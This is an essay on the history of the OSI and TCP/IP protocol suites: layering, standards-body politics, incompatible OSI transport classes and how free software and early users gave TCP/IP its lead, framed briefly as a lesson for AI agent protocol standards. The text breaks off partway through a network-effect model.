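# Why the OSI protocols lost to TCP/IP, and what that suggests for AI agent standards

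## Network protocols, standards bodies and the two rival suites

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) and TCP/IP are two families of rules for connecting computers. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the backers of each competed to make it the world's standard. International committees wrote OSI, with the support of most governments, telephone companies and large computer makers. TCP/IP grew out of a research programme funded by the US Department of Defense. The Internet runs on TCP/IP, while OSI is now mostly a model for teaching how networks work.

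A protocol is a set of rules for the format and order of the messages that systems exchange. It specifies, for example, which bits of a message hold the address, how a receiver acknowledges a message, and what the sender does if no acknowledgement arrives. OSI and TCP/IP are both protocol suites, which are families of protocols that work together. A protocol is useless if only one machine uses it, and each new user makes it more useful to all the others. Economists call this a network effect, and it gives people a strong reason to choose whatever they expect everyone else to choose.

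### Why protocols come in layers

Sending a message between computers involves very different problems, from putting a voltage on a wire to agreeing on a character set, so designers split the work into layers. Each layer adds to the service provided by the layer below, as Zimmermann explained in *OSI Reference Model* (1980), and depends only on what that service is, not on how the lower layer performs it. Engineers can therefore replace copper with optical fibre at the bottom without rewriting the mail program at the top.

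How to divide network functions into layers is a matter of judgement. Hubert Zimmermann, a French engineer who chaired OSI's working group on architecture, wanted enough layers to separate different functions, but not so many that fitting them together became a burden. In an interview for History of Computer Communications' *Open System Interconnection (OSI) 1975*, he recalled that delegates had proposed schemes of five, six and seven layers, and that they chose the one with seven because "it was not worse than the others".

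*Requirements for Internet Hosts* (Braden, 1989) sets out TCP/IP's four layers for anyone writing Internet software. These layers correspond approximately to OSI's.

| OSI layer | Job | Nearest TCP/IP layer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Application | Selects the service a program needs, such as mail or file transfer | Application |
| 6 Presentation | Converts codes and data formats | Application |
| 5 Session | Coordinates the exchange between two programs | No separate layer |
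| 4 Transport | Looks after the data from end to end | Transport (TCP or UDP) |
| 3 Network | Switches and routes | Internet (IP) |
| 2 Data link | Moves data across one physical link | Link |
| 1 Physical | Puts bits on the wire | Left to the connected network |

When someone in London sends an email to Boston over TCP/IP, the mail program hands the text to TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol. TCP cuts the text into pieces and adds a header with a sequence number to each, forming segments. IP, the Internet Protocol, adds a second header with the addresses of the two computers, turning each segment into a datagram. The link layer adds a third header for the local network, and the resulting frame goes out over the cable.

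A router at the edge of that network removes the frame, reads the IP address, picks the next network and wraps the datagram in a new frame. (Internet engineers of the 1980s called routers "gateways", a word that now more often means a system that translates between two protocols.) Further routers do the same until the datagram reaches Boston. The computer there removes the headers in reverse order, TCP puts the segments back in sequence, and the mail program receives the text. If a segment goes missing, the computer in London gets no acknowledgement and sends it again. The routers keep no record of the connection, so it can survive if one of them fails. An OSI message moves down and up the layers in the same way, but with more headers.

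### Datagrams and virtual circuits

Both suites rest on packet switching, which Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain invented independently in the 1960s. A packet-switched network breaks data into blocks and sends many users' blocks over the same lines, whereas a telephone exchange of that time reserved a complete path for each call. ARPA, the US defence research agency, built the first such network, the ARPANET, in 1969.

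*Computer Network Interconnection Problems and Prospects*, a 1977 survey by the US government's National Bureau of Standards, defines two services that a packet network can offer its customers. With datagrams, the network accepts each packet separately, with its full address, and delivers it independently of the rest. Packets may therefore arrive in any order, and the receiving machine has to sort them. With a virtual circuit, the sender first sets up a call, during which the network may reserve resources. Packets then arrive in the order they were sent, and each needs only a short label identifying its call.

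Almost everyone wanted data to arrive complete and in order. TCP gives programs a connection that behaves much like a circuit, although the IP datagrams beneath it may arrive damaged, duplicated or not at all. The disagreement was over whether the network or the computers at each end should make delivery reliable. Vint Cerf, one of TCP's two designers, argued that the computers at each end had to check anyway, because only they could confirm that the data had arrived, so a network that also guaranteed delivery was duplicating their work. However, virtual circuits, in which the network guaranteed delivery, left less work for the customer's computer.

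In most countries a single state monopoly ran the lines, and it also had a financial interest in where reliability was handled. It could sell reliability as a service if the network provided it, but would be left only carrying packets if the computers did. Louis Pouzin, who led the French research network Cyclades and designed its datagram service, remarked that the telephone engineers did "not object to packet switching, as long as it looks just like circuit switching". The historian Andrew Russell quotes him in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013).

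### Kinds of standard, and the bodies behind them

People use the word "standard" for at least three things. A formal standard comes from a recognised body that follows fixed procedures, often with national delegations. A consortium standard comes from companies or institutions that agree on a specification, as Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), Intel and Xerox did for the local network Ethernet. A de facto standard is a specification that many people use, whoever wrote it, so a formal or consortium standard can also become a de facto one. OSI was a formal standard from the start, while TCP/IP became the de facto standard by the mid-1990s.

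Two international bodies shared the formal work. One was ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a federation that answers to its member national standards institutes. Its standards are voluntary. A computer company that wanted to influence them went through its national institute, which in the United States was the American National Standards Institute.

The International Telegraph and Telephone Consultative Committee (CCITT) belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Its members were governments, most of which ran their telephones through a postal, telegraph and telephone administration (PTT). The State Department represented the United States. In a 1995 textbook chapter, *Organizational matters* (Packetizer), John Larmouth calls the CCITT the "club of the PTTs" and says one of its unwritten aims was to keep them profitable. The CCITT's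 Recommendations bound UN members that offered the international services they covered, so in some ways they had more force than ISO's standards.

Formally, ISO dealt with the customer's equipment and the CCITT with the network and the interface to it, but each wrote its own version of the rules where those areas met. Larmouth's example is X.400, OSI's electronic mail standard. In the CCITT's text, mail crossed borders only through relays run by the telephone operators, while ISO's text also recognised direct exchange between private systems in different countries.

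The American side had a much shorter chain of command. ARPA (later DARPA) answered to the Defense Department and settled technical questions largely by choosing what to fund. In 1979 Cerf, by then at ARPA, formed a small panel to advise on the network's design. It grew into the Internet Activities Board (IAB), which oversaw the architecture and answered at first to the American agencies that funded the research. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which wrote the specifications under the IAB, was open to any engineer and had no national delegations.

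Ordinary customers had little influence in the formal standards bodies. The National Bureau of Standards noted in 1977 that telecommunications users had no organised forum for expressing their preferences and had played no significant part in recent standards decisions.

### How one group became two camps, 1972–1977

The people who later fought over OSI and TCP/IP began as colleagues. On 24 October 1972, at a conference in Washington, network designers from several countries formed what became the International Network Working Group (INWG), chaired by Cerf. They wanted a single protocol for sending data across networks of different kinds. Active members included Davies, Pouzin, Zimmermann and Alexander McKenzie of BBN, an American firm that worked on the ARPANET. McKenzie's eyewitness account draws on the group's numbered papers.

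By the spring of 1974, INWG had two candidate protocols, one from Cerf and Robert Kahn of ARPA and the other from Zimmermann and Michel Elie of Cyclades. Both numbered and acknowledged data and could resend what was lost. McKenzie explains in *INWG and the Conception of the Internet* that they differed mainly in how they handled a packet too large for the next network. Cerf and Kahn let the router cut the packet at any byte and left the receiving computer to reassemble it. Zimmermann and Elie required every network to carry pieces of a fixed size, so that no router would have to cut one.

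McKenzie saw "almost no significant differences" between the two and proposed a merger in December 1974. Pouzin saw a larger problem with the American scheme. He recalled in History of Computer Communications' *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) 1973-1976* that it combined, in one protocol, matters that belonged to the PTTs and matters that belonged to the computer people. He thought it technically sound but "politically unacceptable".

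Even so, Cerf, Zimmermann, McKenzie and Roger Scantlebury of Britain's National Physical Laboratory met in London in July 1975 and agreed on a joint design in less than a week. INWG's member organisations approved it by 25.8 votes to 7.5, with 8.7 abstaining (some had split their single vote). But the two institutions that mattered most, the CCITT and ARPA, both declined to adopt it. The CCITT, where telephone engineers were in the majority, rejected it as risky and untested, and in August 1976 adopted X.25, a standard for virtual circuits. Kahn announced that ARPA's researchers were too close to finishing their own protocol to switch.

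IEEE Spectrum dates the CCITT's rejection of the proposal to 1975 and gives it as Cerf's reason for resigning as chair late that year. But according to McKenzie, the ballot closed on 15 January 1976, and the proposal went to the CCITT and ISO only after that. McKenzie's dates look more reliable because he was working from the papers. It was probably already clear in 1975 that the CCITT would choose virtual circuits, so Cerf may have resigned before a formal refusal. He left Stanford University and joined Kahn at ARPA, where they could direct the work among ARPA's own contractors.

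McKenzie doubts ARPA's excuse, because TCP/IP went through at least four more revisions before its "final" specification in 1980. Cerf's defence was that nobody had tested the compromise, whereas TCP existed as running software. Early in 1975 ARPA had paid three teams, at Stanford, BBN and University College London, to implement the same TCP specification separately and see whether the results would work together. ARPA thus gave more weight to code in three laboratories than to a design that had won a vote, at a time when either design could still have been changed easily. ARPA also had the largest research budget of any of the groups, and McKenzie thinks this is why its choice prevailed in the long run.

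The Europeans needed a standards body of their own and turned to ISO. In March 1977 ISO's subcommittee on data communications decided that protocols between computers were not mature enough to standardise. A week later its parent committee overruled it despite American opposition and set up a new subcommittee for Open Systems Interconnection. Charles Bachman, a database specialist from the American computer maker Honeywell, became chairman, and the first meeting opened in Washington on 28 February 1978.

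OSI adopted datagrams gradually. Cerf recalled Zimmermann telling him in Geneva in 1977 that he would start with virtual circuits, the only thing he could sell, and introduce datagrams once people were comfortable. OSI's committees later wrote a datagram protocol modeled on IP. The reference model took longer to include datagrams. ITU (1994) lists "connectionless transmission", their formal name, among the additions in that year's revision.

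### The third competitor, and the order of events

McKenzie once believed that OSI would never have happened if ARPA had accepted the compromise. He came to think it was probably inevitable, because computer makers and PTTs were in conflict with each other and both were in conflict with IBM. IBM had launched its own Systems Network Architecture (SNA) in 1974, and DEC followed with DECnet in 1975. Both were proprietary, meaning that one company controlled the specification and designed it around its own machines. Both also worked and were available to buy. By the end of the 1970s, IBM's networking business was, on some measures, about a hundred times the size of the ARPANET.

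For much of the 1980s, OSI supporters would have named SNA, not TCP/IP, as their main rival. Firms such as General Motors, with dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers on incompatible equipment, backed OSI to avoid depending on any single maker. Pouzin still described a three-way choice in 1991. He wrote that governments and companies kept recommending OSI, but that it was quicker to buy one maker's network or to connect mixed equipment with TCP products.

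The table runs to the end of NSFNET, the network for American academic researchers. *A Personal History of the Early Internet* (Jennings, 2025) dates the network from 1985 to 1995.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1972 | Network designers form INWG in Washington |
| May 1974 | Cerf and Kahn publish the design that becomes TCP/IP |
| 1974 | IBM launches SNA |
| Early 1975 | ARPA pays three teams to write TCP software |
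| 1975 | DEC launches DECnet |
| Late 1975 | Cerf resigns as INWG chairman and accepts a post at ARPA |
| Early 1976 | INWG sends its compromise to the CCITT and ISO |
| August 1976 | The CCITT adopts X.25 |
| March 1977 | ISO creates the OSI subcommittee |
| 1980 | The US Defense Department publishes TCP and IP as standards |
| January 1983 | ARPA makes TCP/IP compulsory on the ARPANET |
| 1984 | ISO and the CCITT publish the seven-layer reference model |
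| 1985 | The US National Research Council advises the Defense Department to move to OSI |
| 1985 | NSFNET begins |
| 1988 | The US Commerce Department orders federal agencies to buy OSI products from August 1990 |
| 1989 | Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, gives a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and receives a standing ovation |
| 1991 | Tim Berners-Lee releases the World Wide Web |
| 1992 | The US National Science Foundation allows commercial traffic on its network |
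| July 1992 | Internet engineers revolt against a plan to adopt an OSI protocol |
| 1995 | NSFNET ends |

Software companies are now choosing protocols again, this time for AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools or other agents. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google published Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents find each other and hand over tasks. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The OSI story raises the questions of what decides which protocol wins and whether safety features survive the contest. Safety features here are the parts of a protocol that identify the parties, limit or record what they do, or let a person refuse an action.

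## How ISO committees wrote OSI, and why products did not interoperate

ISO's new subcommittee, SC16, designed the whole structure, a seven-layer reference model, before it wrote any protocols. It did this so that separate groups could work on separate layers at the same time. The model's backers also hoped that an agreed outline would steer the market before IBM or the CCITT could set the rules without them.

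The first plenary meeting, in 1978, lasted three days and drew dozens of delegates from ten countries and observers from four international organisations. Every country's paper proposed layers. The American paper drew on Honeywell's network design, Bachman recalled in an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2018). Bachman, who chaired the meeting, was ready to stop there, but Zimmermann stayed into the evening with a few others, cutting and pasting. By his account in History of Computer Communications, they produced about twelve pages containing the basic ingredients of the final model. ISO took another five years to approve the model as a standard.

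### The road to an international standard

A text went from working draft to draft proposal, then to draft international standard and finally to international standard. Only national bodies could submit papers or vote. John Larmouth, who took part in the work, describes the process in his Packetizer chapter. A new project began with a three-month postal ballot and generally needed at least five national bodies willing to contribute. Delegates then revised the text from meeting to meeting until they thought it was complete and registered it as a draft proposal.

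Another postal ballot followed, and the comments usually ran longer than the document. An editor called a meeting to rewrite the text so that countries that had voted no could accept it. If the text changed too much, the countries voted again. The draft international standard went through a similar round, with public comment and a French translation added. Most steps took about a year, so four or five years could pass between the first registered draft and the printed standard.

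The dates of two central OSI documents show the pace of the committees' work. The dates for the reference model come from History of Computer Communications' *ISO/OSI (Open Systems Interconnection)*, and most of those for the transport protocol come from the draft that ISO (1984) put to the vote.

| Stage | Reference model | Transport protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Working draft | July 1979 | Under study from 1979 |
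| Draft proposal | November 1980 | June 1982, with a second ballot in 1983 |
| Draft international standard | January 1982 | Still out to ballot in April 1984 |
| International standard | Approved May 1983, published 1984 | Published later as ISO 8073 |

Each major participant in ISO had something close to a veto. The reference model won its last ballot by 22 votes to 2, with one abstention, but ISO held it back while trying to satisfy the United States, which had voted no. American delegates had argued since at least 1980 that the model should be a technical report, which nobody would have to follow. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, a message to an Internet history mailing list, describes OSI's rule as unanimity, in contrast to the Internet's "rough consensus", under which a strong majority can proceed over a few objections. ISO's own definition of consensus, according to Larmouth,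 was a little looser than unanimity, requiring that "none of the major participants is extremely unhappy with the outcome".

### What the delegates wanted

In a 1978 talk quoted by IEEE Spectrum, Bachman described how hard agreement would be, asking his audience to imagine ten competing computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations trying to agree on anything "within the foreseeable future". John Day, an ARPANET protocol designer in the American delegation, recalled that everyone knew the lines between layers would also divide the market, and so decide who got paid.

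Day is also the main witness on IBM, whose representatives worked under its director of standards, Joseph De Blasi. He wrote in a 2008 book that IBM's representatives intervened so skilfully in the other delegates' fights over market share that they "played them like a violin". In *The Great Debate*, another mailing-list message, Day (2026) remembers IBM as "trying to stonewall everything".

In *Some Network History* (2020), however, a former DEC engineer who worked on OSI from 1980 to 1991 recalls that IBM never really tried to influence the lower layers or make them resemble SNA. The two accounts could both be true if IBM wanted delay more than any particular design. IBM already sold a working network, so it had little to lose by waiting.

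IBM did push a design of its own in 1987, when it proposed part of SNA as OSI's standard for transaction processing. DEC's chief technical officer sent the engineer to Tokyo to stop it. Committees almost never cancelled a project once it had begun, so he got this one diverted into a study of what transaction processing required, and IBM seems to have dropped the idea. He adds that an experienced chairman could sink a project by assigning it to a well-meaning person who never finished anything. So IBM was not the only company that used delay. Under the procedure, any company that disliked a proposal had several easy ways to slow it down, while its supporters had few ways to speed it up.

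One advantage of having countries vote, rather than individuals, was that a large company could not gain votes by packing a meeting with its own staff. Day says he used this more than once to thwart IBM.

### How a dispute became an option

If delegates could not agree on one design, they could standardise two. Larmouth quotes a saying that everyone at ISO meetings knew: "If you can't agree, make it optional, or better still, another Standard!"

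The most damaging case was in the network layer, where the dispute between virtual circuits and datagrams resumed. OSI called the virtual-circuit service, which X.25 provided, the connection-oriented network service (CONS), and the datagram service the connectionless network service (CLNS).

Telephone administrations wanted CONS. Larmouth's commercial explanation, in Packetizer's *World-wide connection*, is that it is hard to charge customers for packets the network has thrown away. Computer makers that sold their own switches tended to want CLNS, because it let the switches be simple, fast and cheap. But the division was not tidy. British universities had built large X.25 networks, and Day recalls that many European computer companies sided with the CCITT. The US National Bureau of Standards wanted the government to adopt OSI, but its own local network used datagrams, so it needed CLNS too.

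ISO's division of labour favoured the telephone companies at first. SC16 handled the top four layers, while the older data communications subcommittee, SC6, kept the bottom three. SC6 worked on its connection-oriented standards first, and the reference model required a connection before any communication. Day says the United States got an addendum on connectionless transmission only after threatening to pull out. The addendum is dated 1987, three years after the model it amended.

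By then the DEC engineer chaired the group responsible for the network layer, which had spent years trying to combine the two services before letting them proceed in parallel. DEC led the connectionless side, which produced the Connectionless Network Protocol (CLNP), a relatively simple design that he says had no options.

CLNP works much like IP. Each message can hold just under 64 kilobytes of data, and a router splits any message that is too long for the next link. If one fragment is lost, the whole message is lost, because the network does not resend anything. A router that discards a message can notify the sender, but the notice may also be lost. CLNP addresses can be up to 20 bytes long, compared with four in IP, which is one reason some Internet engineers wanted to adopt CLNP in 1992.

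The split in the network layer led to an even wider split in the transport layer above it. A transport protocol makes up for what the network fails to do, so people who expected different networks wanted different transport protocols. ISO standardised five, which it called classes.

| Class | What it does | Network it was designed for |
|---|---|---|
| TP0 | Provides a basic connection | Reliable |
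| TP1 | Recovers when the network breaks or resets a connection | Accurate, but interrupts too often |
| TP2 | Lets several transport connections share one network connection | Reliable |
| TP3 | Combines TP1's recovery with TP2's sharing | Accurate, but interrupts too often |
| TP4 | Also detects and repairs loss, damage, duplication and wrong order | Unreliable |

TP0 suited the CCITT because it matched an existing CCITT standard for office text terminals. TP4 suited the National Bureau of Standards and DEC, and did much the same job as TCP. The DEC engineer designed TP4 over 18 months in the European Computer Manufacturers Association, which drafted the classes for ISO. Four classes already existed, because some members wanted the network to provide all the reliability and others wanted the transport protocol to repair a few kinds of error. He says a complete product had to contain five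 separate protocols. All five classes stayed in, despite a US vote against the transport draft in 1982. History of Computer Communications reports that the United States objected because the classes were incompatible and, in its view, nobody could implement the draft.

Bargaining also shaped the upper layers. Day says the CCITT got control of the session layer in the deal to develop OSI jointly, and designed it around videotex, an early service for reading information on a screen. The DEC engineer could not name one application that used the session layer for more than passing data through.

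### Two products that comply and cannot talk

In their paper on the reference model, Day and Zimmermann explained that a system that conformed to OSI standards would be "open" to communication with any other system, anywhere in the world, that followed the same standards.

But suppose that in 1990 a British university and an American federal agency each run a mail server, and both servers have a line to the same X.25 network, so bits can travel between them. The British server runs TP0 over X.25, while the American one runs TP4 over CLNP because US government purchasing rules require it.

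1. The British server places an X.25 call to the American one.
2. It sends a TP0 connection request directly over that call.
3. The American server uses X.25 only as a link for carrying CLNP messages. It looks for a CLNP header, finds a transport message instead, and cannot process it.
4. Even if an engineer got round this, the servers would still have to agree on a transport class. The caller lists the classes it can use and the other side picks one. The British server offers only TP0, which the American server does not have.

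Both suppliers followed the rules. ISO's 1984 transport draft required every product to include TP0 or TP2, and any product with TP4 to include TP2. The British server complies by including only TP0, and the American one by including TP2 and TP4. Adding TP0 to the American server would not help it over CLNP, because TP0 relies on the network not to lose data.

Larmouth pointed out that the standards gave two machines no way to negotiate which network service to use. He warned that conforming OSI systems could divide into "two non-communicating parts". In a technical report, ISO/IEC (1991) acknowledged that systems using the two network protocols "cannot interconnect". The report described a relay between them, but the relay broke OSI's layering rules, and ISO never made it a standard.

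By then the problem was practical. West (1989), who was working on it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (formerly the National Bureau of Standards), saw the United States moving towards TP4 over CLNP and Europe towards a different arrangement. European and American research networks called a workshop on the split in July 1990, and Gross and Clyne (1990), in *Draft Report on the Workshop on CO/CL Interworking*, named the same two combinations as the example above. Nine months later, 13 years after OSI's first plenary, Rose (1991) wrote in *CO/CL Interworking* that few of OSI's combinations of transport and network protocols worked with each other.

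### Profiles, and two kinds of test

The remedy was the profile, a document that picks one set of options for a particular purpose. A profile might specify OSI mail over TP4 over CLNP, and a buyer could order products that followed it. In 1982, General Motors issued an early profile for factory equipment, the Manufacturing Automation Protocol.

Suppliers also had to agree on details that the standards left open. In December 1982 Graube, an engineer at the instrument maker Tektronix, gathered people from about six companies to discuss OSI transport software. His company's lawyers, worried about antitrust law, told him never to do it again. The National Bureau of Standards could host such meetings safely because it was a government body. History of Computer Communications dates the bureau's first workshop for OSI implementers to February 1983. Day complains that these workshops usually clashed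 with OSI meetings elsewhere, so the people writing the software did not meet the people writing the standards. He suspects that IBM encouraged the clashes.

A profile helps only if both parties follow the same one. The United States, Europe and the Pacific countries each had groups writing them, and ISO later began publishing international ones. If an American profile specified TP4 running over CLNP and a European one specified TP0 running over X.25, products could interoperate within each region but still not across the two. In 1995 Larmouth still could not say whether profiles had succeeded. He thought many did little more than record the minimum that the base standard already required.

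Testing had a similar weakness. In a conformance test, a test system sends messages to one product and compares the replies with those the standard allows. In an interoperability test, engineers connect two products and see whether the mail arrives. The British and American servers could both pass a conformance test but would fail an interoperability test. Conformance tests were also incomplete. According to ISO's transport draft, there were too many valid message sequences to check them all, so testers could only try a sample. Two products could therefore follow the same profile, pass the same test and still fail on a sequence that nobody had tried.

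The Internet's developers relied more on connecting real programs. Landweber (2015), in *Untold Internet*, credits them with continuous testing of prototype code for interoperability, and says OSI had "built-in barriers" to it. He was on the Internet side, so he is hardly neutral, but ISO's own technical report supports his claim about OSI.

### Paper copies and impatient friends

Anyone who wanted to write OSI software had to buy the standards on paper, one copy at a time. Day explains that ISO supported itself this way, and that it suited most of ISO's work because a company that made screws would buy one copy of the standard for screw threads and seldom look at it. But with OSI, every engineer needed a copy. Day and others argued that ISO would earn more by binding the standards together and selling them at the price of technical books, but they could not persuade ISO.

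As late as 1995, neither ISO nor the ITU supplied its documents electronically, while the Internet's specifications were free. One OSI text became available for free in April 1984, when McKenzie, the INWG veteran, issued a retyped copy of ISO's draft transport protocol as an Internet document. The price of paper copies was trivial for DEC or IBM, but probably mattered more to students and small firms.

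By the end of the decade OSI's supporters were losing patience. In 1989 Carpenter gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" at a European meeting and received a standing ovation, which he recalled as the only one he ever got at a technical conference. Pouzin's 1991 essay "Ten Years of OSI—Maturity or Infancy?" found that OSI was slower to put to work than its rivals. Carpenter had promoted OSI, and Pouzin's datagrams had inspired half of its network layer, so their doubts are much better evidence that it was in trouble than the jokes Internet engineers had been making for years.

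### Was openness the fatal flaw?

Russell argues in IEEE Spectrum that OSI's fatal flaw came from its commitment to openness. Because any interested party had the right to take part, the committees filled with people with incompatible aims, including some who wanted to obstruct the work. Hundreds of engineers attended, and they could dispute anything, even the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply".

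The committees' openness is debatable. Karl Auerbach, a network engineer, recalled that his small company considered joining but found the fees suited to a company of IBM's size. Day replied that in the United States the only requirement for taking part in ISO's work was to attend a meeting. Both can be right, because attending meetings in Paris, Tokyo and Berlin also cost money.

The main objection to Russell's thesis is that committees have written many successful standards, as he accepts. Larmouth gives the CCITT all the credit for making telephones and fax machines work across the world. A committee can succeed even when it settles a dispute by issuing several standards. The engineers who standardised local networks could not choose between Ethernet and two rival designs, so they approved all three, and Ethernet thrived. But an office can install Ethernet whatever an office in another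 country has installed, because routers connect different kinds of local network. In OSI's network and transport layers, both ends had to make the same choice.

ISO could also approve good work quickly when one small team had written it. DEC engineers designed IS-IS, a protocol that routers use to find paths through a network, and it went through ISO with hardly any changes. A DEC engineer later studied why the IETF had done so much better than ISO, and concluded that it was because two or three people wrote each Internet standard before the committee discussed it.

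So the trouble came more from asking companies with opposed interests to negotiate the design than from admitting so many people. Day says he predicted OSI's failure as soon as ISO and the CCITT agreed to develop it jointly. Larmouth argues that they had no real alternative. The telephone administrations would have rejected a purely connectionless OSI, and some computer makers would have rejected a purely connection-oriented one. ISO had to either leave the choice between the two unsettled or produce a standard that some of its backers would refuse to use. ARPA had avoided that dilemma in 1976 by declining INWG's compromise and continuing to work with its own contractors.

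The committees' procedures do not fully explain why OSI lost to TCP/IP. DEC had a full OSI product several years before it tried to rebuild its own network around OSI, but almost the only buyers were a few academic and research users.

### What remained in use

Some parts of OSI outlived the suite, and each could be separated from the seven layers and used on a TCP/IP network. Many large telephone companies still run the routing protocol IS-IS, which engineers extended to handle IP routes as well as OSI ones. X.500, the OSI standard for directories of people and machines, was too heavy for most desktop computers, so Internet engineers designed a simpler protocol for querying it over TCP/IP, the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP). Companies still use LDAP to look up staff accounts and check passwords. The X.500 series also included X.509, a format for certificates that tie a name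 to a cryptographic key. A web browser checks an X.509 certificate whenever it opens a secure page.

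## How free software and early users gave TCP/IP its lead

While ISO's committees were still voting on transport classes, ARPA was paying programmers to put TCP/IP into the operating systems that researchers already used. The most important was Unix, from AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The University of California, Berkeley, distributed its own improved version to other universities. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the military's networks, subsidised that version's networking software, according to IEEE Spectrum. In 1983 Berkeley released a version with TCP/IP built in, so computer science departments that installed it for other reasons got the network software at no extra cost.

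ARPA could also order its own contractors to use TCP/IP. Computers on the ARPANET had used an older protocol called NCP until 1 January 1983, when ARPA stopped supporting it and any site that had not changed to TCP/IP lost its connection. The order affected only a few hundred machines, nearly all at sites that depended on government money. Ten years later the Internet had more than a million hosts, and nobody had the power to make them all switch.

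Most universities could not join the ARPANET because they had no defence contract. The National Science Foundation (NSF) widened access in 1981 by funding CSNET, a network for computer scientists. Penn State's *Information Sciences* recounts that the NSF then paid for supercomputer centres at several universities and, from 1986, connected them to researchers elsewhere through NSFNET. Dennis Jennings, the network's first programme director, had made TCP/IP compulsory. A campus that wanted to use a supercomputer therefore had to run TCP/IP, and the same connection could serve its other departments.

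In July 1988 the NSF's contractors opened a new 1.5-megabit-per-second backbone, the set of main lines joining the regional networks. The telephone company MCI, which at first thought the request crazy, supplied the lines. IBM, which was still selling SNA, built the switching nodes. According to *From Diversity to Convergence*, Rutter's 2005 history of British networks, the backbone of Britain's academic network, JANET, ran at 256 kilobits per second that year, about a sixth of the American speed.

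The host counts below show the result. A host is a computer with its own address on the network. *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) gives the figures up to 1991, and *Number of hosts connected to the Internet, from 1981 through 1994* (Savetz, 1994) gives the last two.

| Date | Internet hosts |
|---|---|
| August 1981 | 213 |
| August 1983 | 562 |
| October 1984 | 1,024 |
| October 1985 | 1,961 |
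| November 1986 | 5,089 |
| December 1987 | 28,174 |
| October 1988 | 56,000 |
| October 1989 | 159,000 |
| October 1990 | 313,000 |
| October 1991 | 617,000 |
| October 1992 | 1,136,000 |
| October 1993 | 2,056,000 |

Until early 1986, Lottor's figures come from a central list in which nearly every host was registered. After that, they come from a program that collected each domain's list of machines from its server. The program could not collect complete data until about 1988, so some of the jump between 1986 and 1987 may reflect better counting. Lottor treated the later totals as minimums because some servers did not provide their lists. From 1989 the number of hosts roughly doubled every year. In March 1995 the Internet Society's Tony Rutkowski estimated that 9,500 more were joining every day (*Current User Growth of the Internet*, 1995).

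### Running code and free documents

Internet engineers liked to say they believed in "running code", which in practice meant that a specification had to work as software before it could become a full standard. The Internet's 1992 procedures required at least two independent implementations that worked together, plus some experience of using them. By 1996 the rules also applied to each optional feature, and authors had to remove any option for which nobody could show two working implementations. ISO, by contrast, finished the text first and left suppliers to discover which options worked together.

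Requiring two implementations exposes mistakes that a careful reader can miss. Two programmers may read the same sentence in a specification differently, and each may write a program that works with copies of itself. The ambiguity appears only when they connect the two programs, and the authors can then correct the sentence. Braden's 1989 requirements for Internet hosts collected many corrections of this kind.

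TCP/IP's working code still had a design flaw. In October 1986 the Internet began to suffer congestion collapse, in which computers responded to lost data by sending it again and so clogged the lines further. The flow of data between two sites in Berkeley a few hundred metres apart fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson, a researcher at one of the sites, changed TCP so that a sender slows down when data goes missing. Berkeley released the change with its version of Unix in 1988. The change did not alter the format of the messages, so each computer could adopt it without waiting for the others.

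The Internet's specifications appeared in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which anyone on the network could copy without charge. A small firm saved the price of ISO's paper copies, and its engineers could each have a copy and start the same day, without a membership or anyone's permission. If a passage was unclear, they could also look at how Berkeley's program had interpreted it. At first they needed an AT&T licence for that, but in 1989 Berkeley released the networking code separately and let anyone use it in a product.

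Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, described TCP/IP to Russell as "something that's free, available, you just have to load it". He thought OSI was much more complete but expensive, and that the head of a company's computing department would obviously choose TCP/IP.

### Routers and the Interop shows

By the mid-1980s many large organisations had several local networks and computers from several makers. Start-ups sold the routers they needed to join the networks together. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) argues that histories of the Internet have concentrated on government money and university researchers and overlooked these firms. It credits companies such as 3Com and Cisco with comparing the competing standards, building products and explaining to customers why they might want them. American sales of computer communications equipment and services grew from $46 million in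 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988.

People from Stanford University started Cisco in 1984, and by 1993 it had sales of $649 million. Lottor's list of the most common host names in January 1992 includes 207 machines called "cisco", presumably routers whose owners had not renamed them.

The same survey found 181,361 hosts in the .com domain, a quarter of the total and nearly four times as many as in .gov. The NSF did not yet allow ordinary commercial traffic on its backbone, and Lottor warned that some companies listed machines that outsiders could not reach. Many of these firms were probably using TCP/IP to connect their own offices. By the late 1980s, a company could buy TCP/IP products and use them on its own lines, so IEEE Spectrum's description of OSI as "the only game in town" in the 1980s for businesses that wanted to link different kinds of computer seems too strong for those years.

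Buyers still needed to know whether one company's router would work with another's workstation. Dan Lynch, who had run computers on the ARPANET, began organising meetings for TCP/IP suppliers in 1986. These grew into a trade show called Interop, short for interoperability. In 1988 its show network connected products from 54 suppliers. If a product couldn't exchange data with the others, its supplier's customers and competitors could see the failure, which gave the supplier a strong reason to fix it. OSI's supporters also held public demonstrations, notably at the Autofact shows for factory equipment, but by 1988 the Interop exhibitors were selling to people who already had tens of thousands of TCP/IP machines.

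### When the worse suite wins

A simple model shows why the number of existing users could matter more than the quality of the design. The economist Brian Arthur studied models of this kind in the 1980s. Suppose that each new user chooses between the two suites, and picks TCP/IP when

v_T + b·n_T > v_O + b·n_O

Here v_T and v_O are the values of TCP/IP and OSI to someone who has nobody to talk to, after subtracting the cost of installing them. The number of people already using each suite is n_T or n_O, and b is what a user gains from each of them. Rearranging gives the lead that TCP/IP needs:

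n_T − n_O > (v_O − v_T) / b

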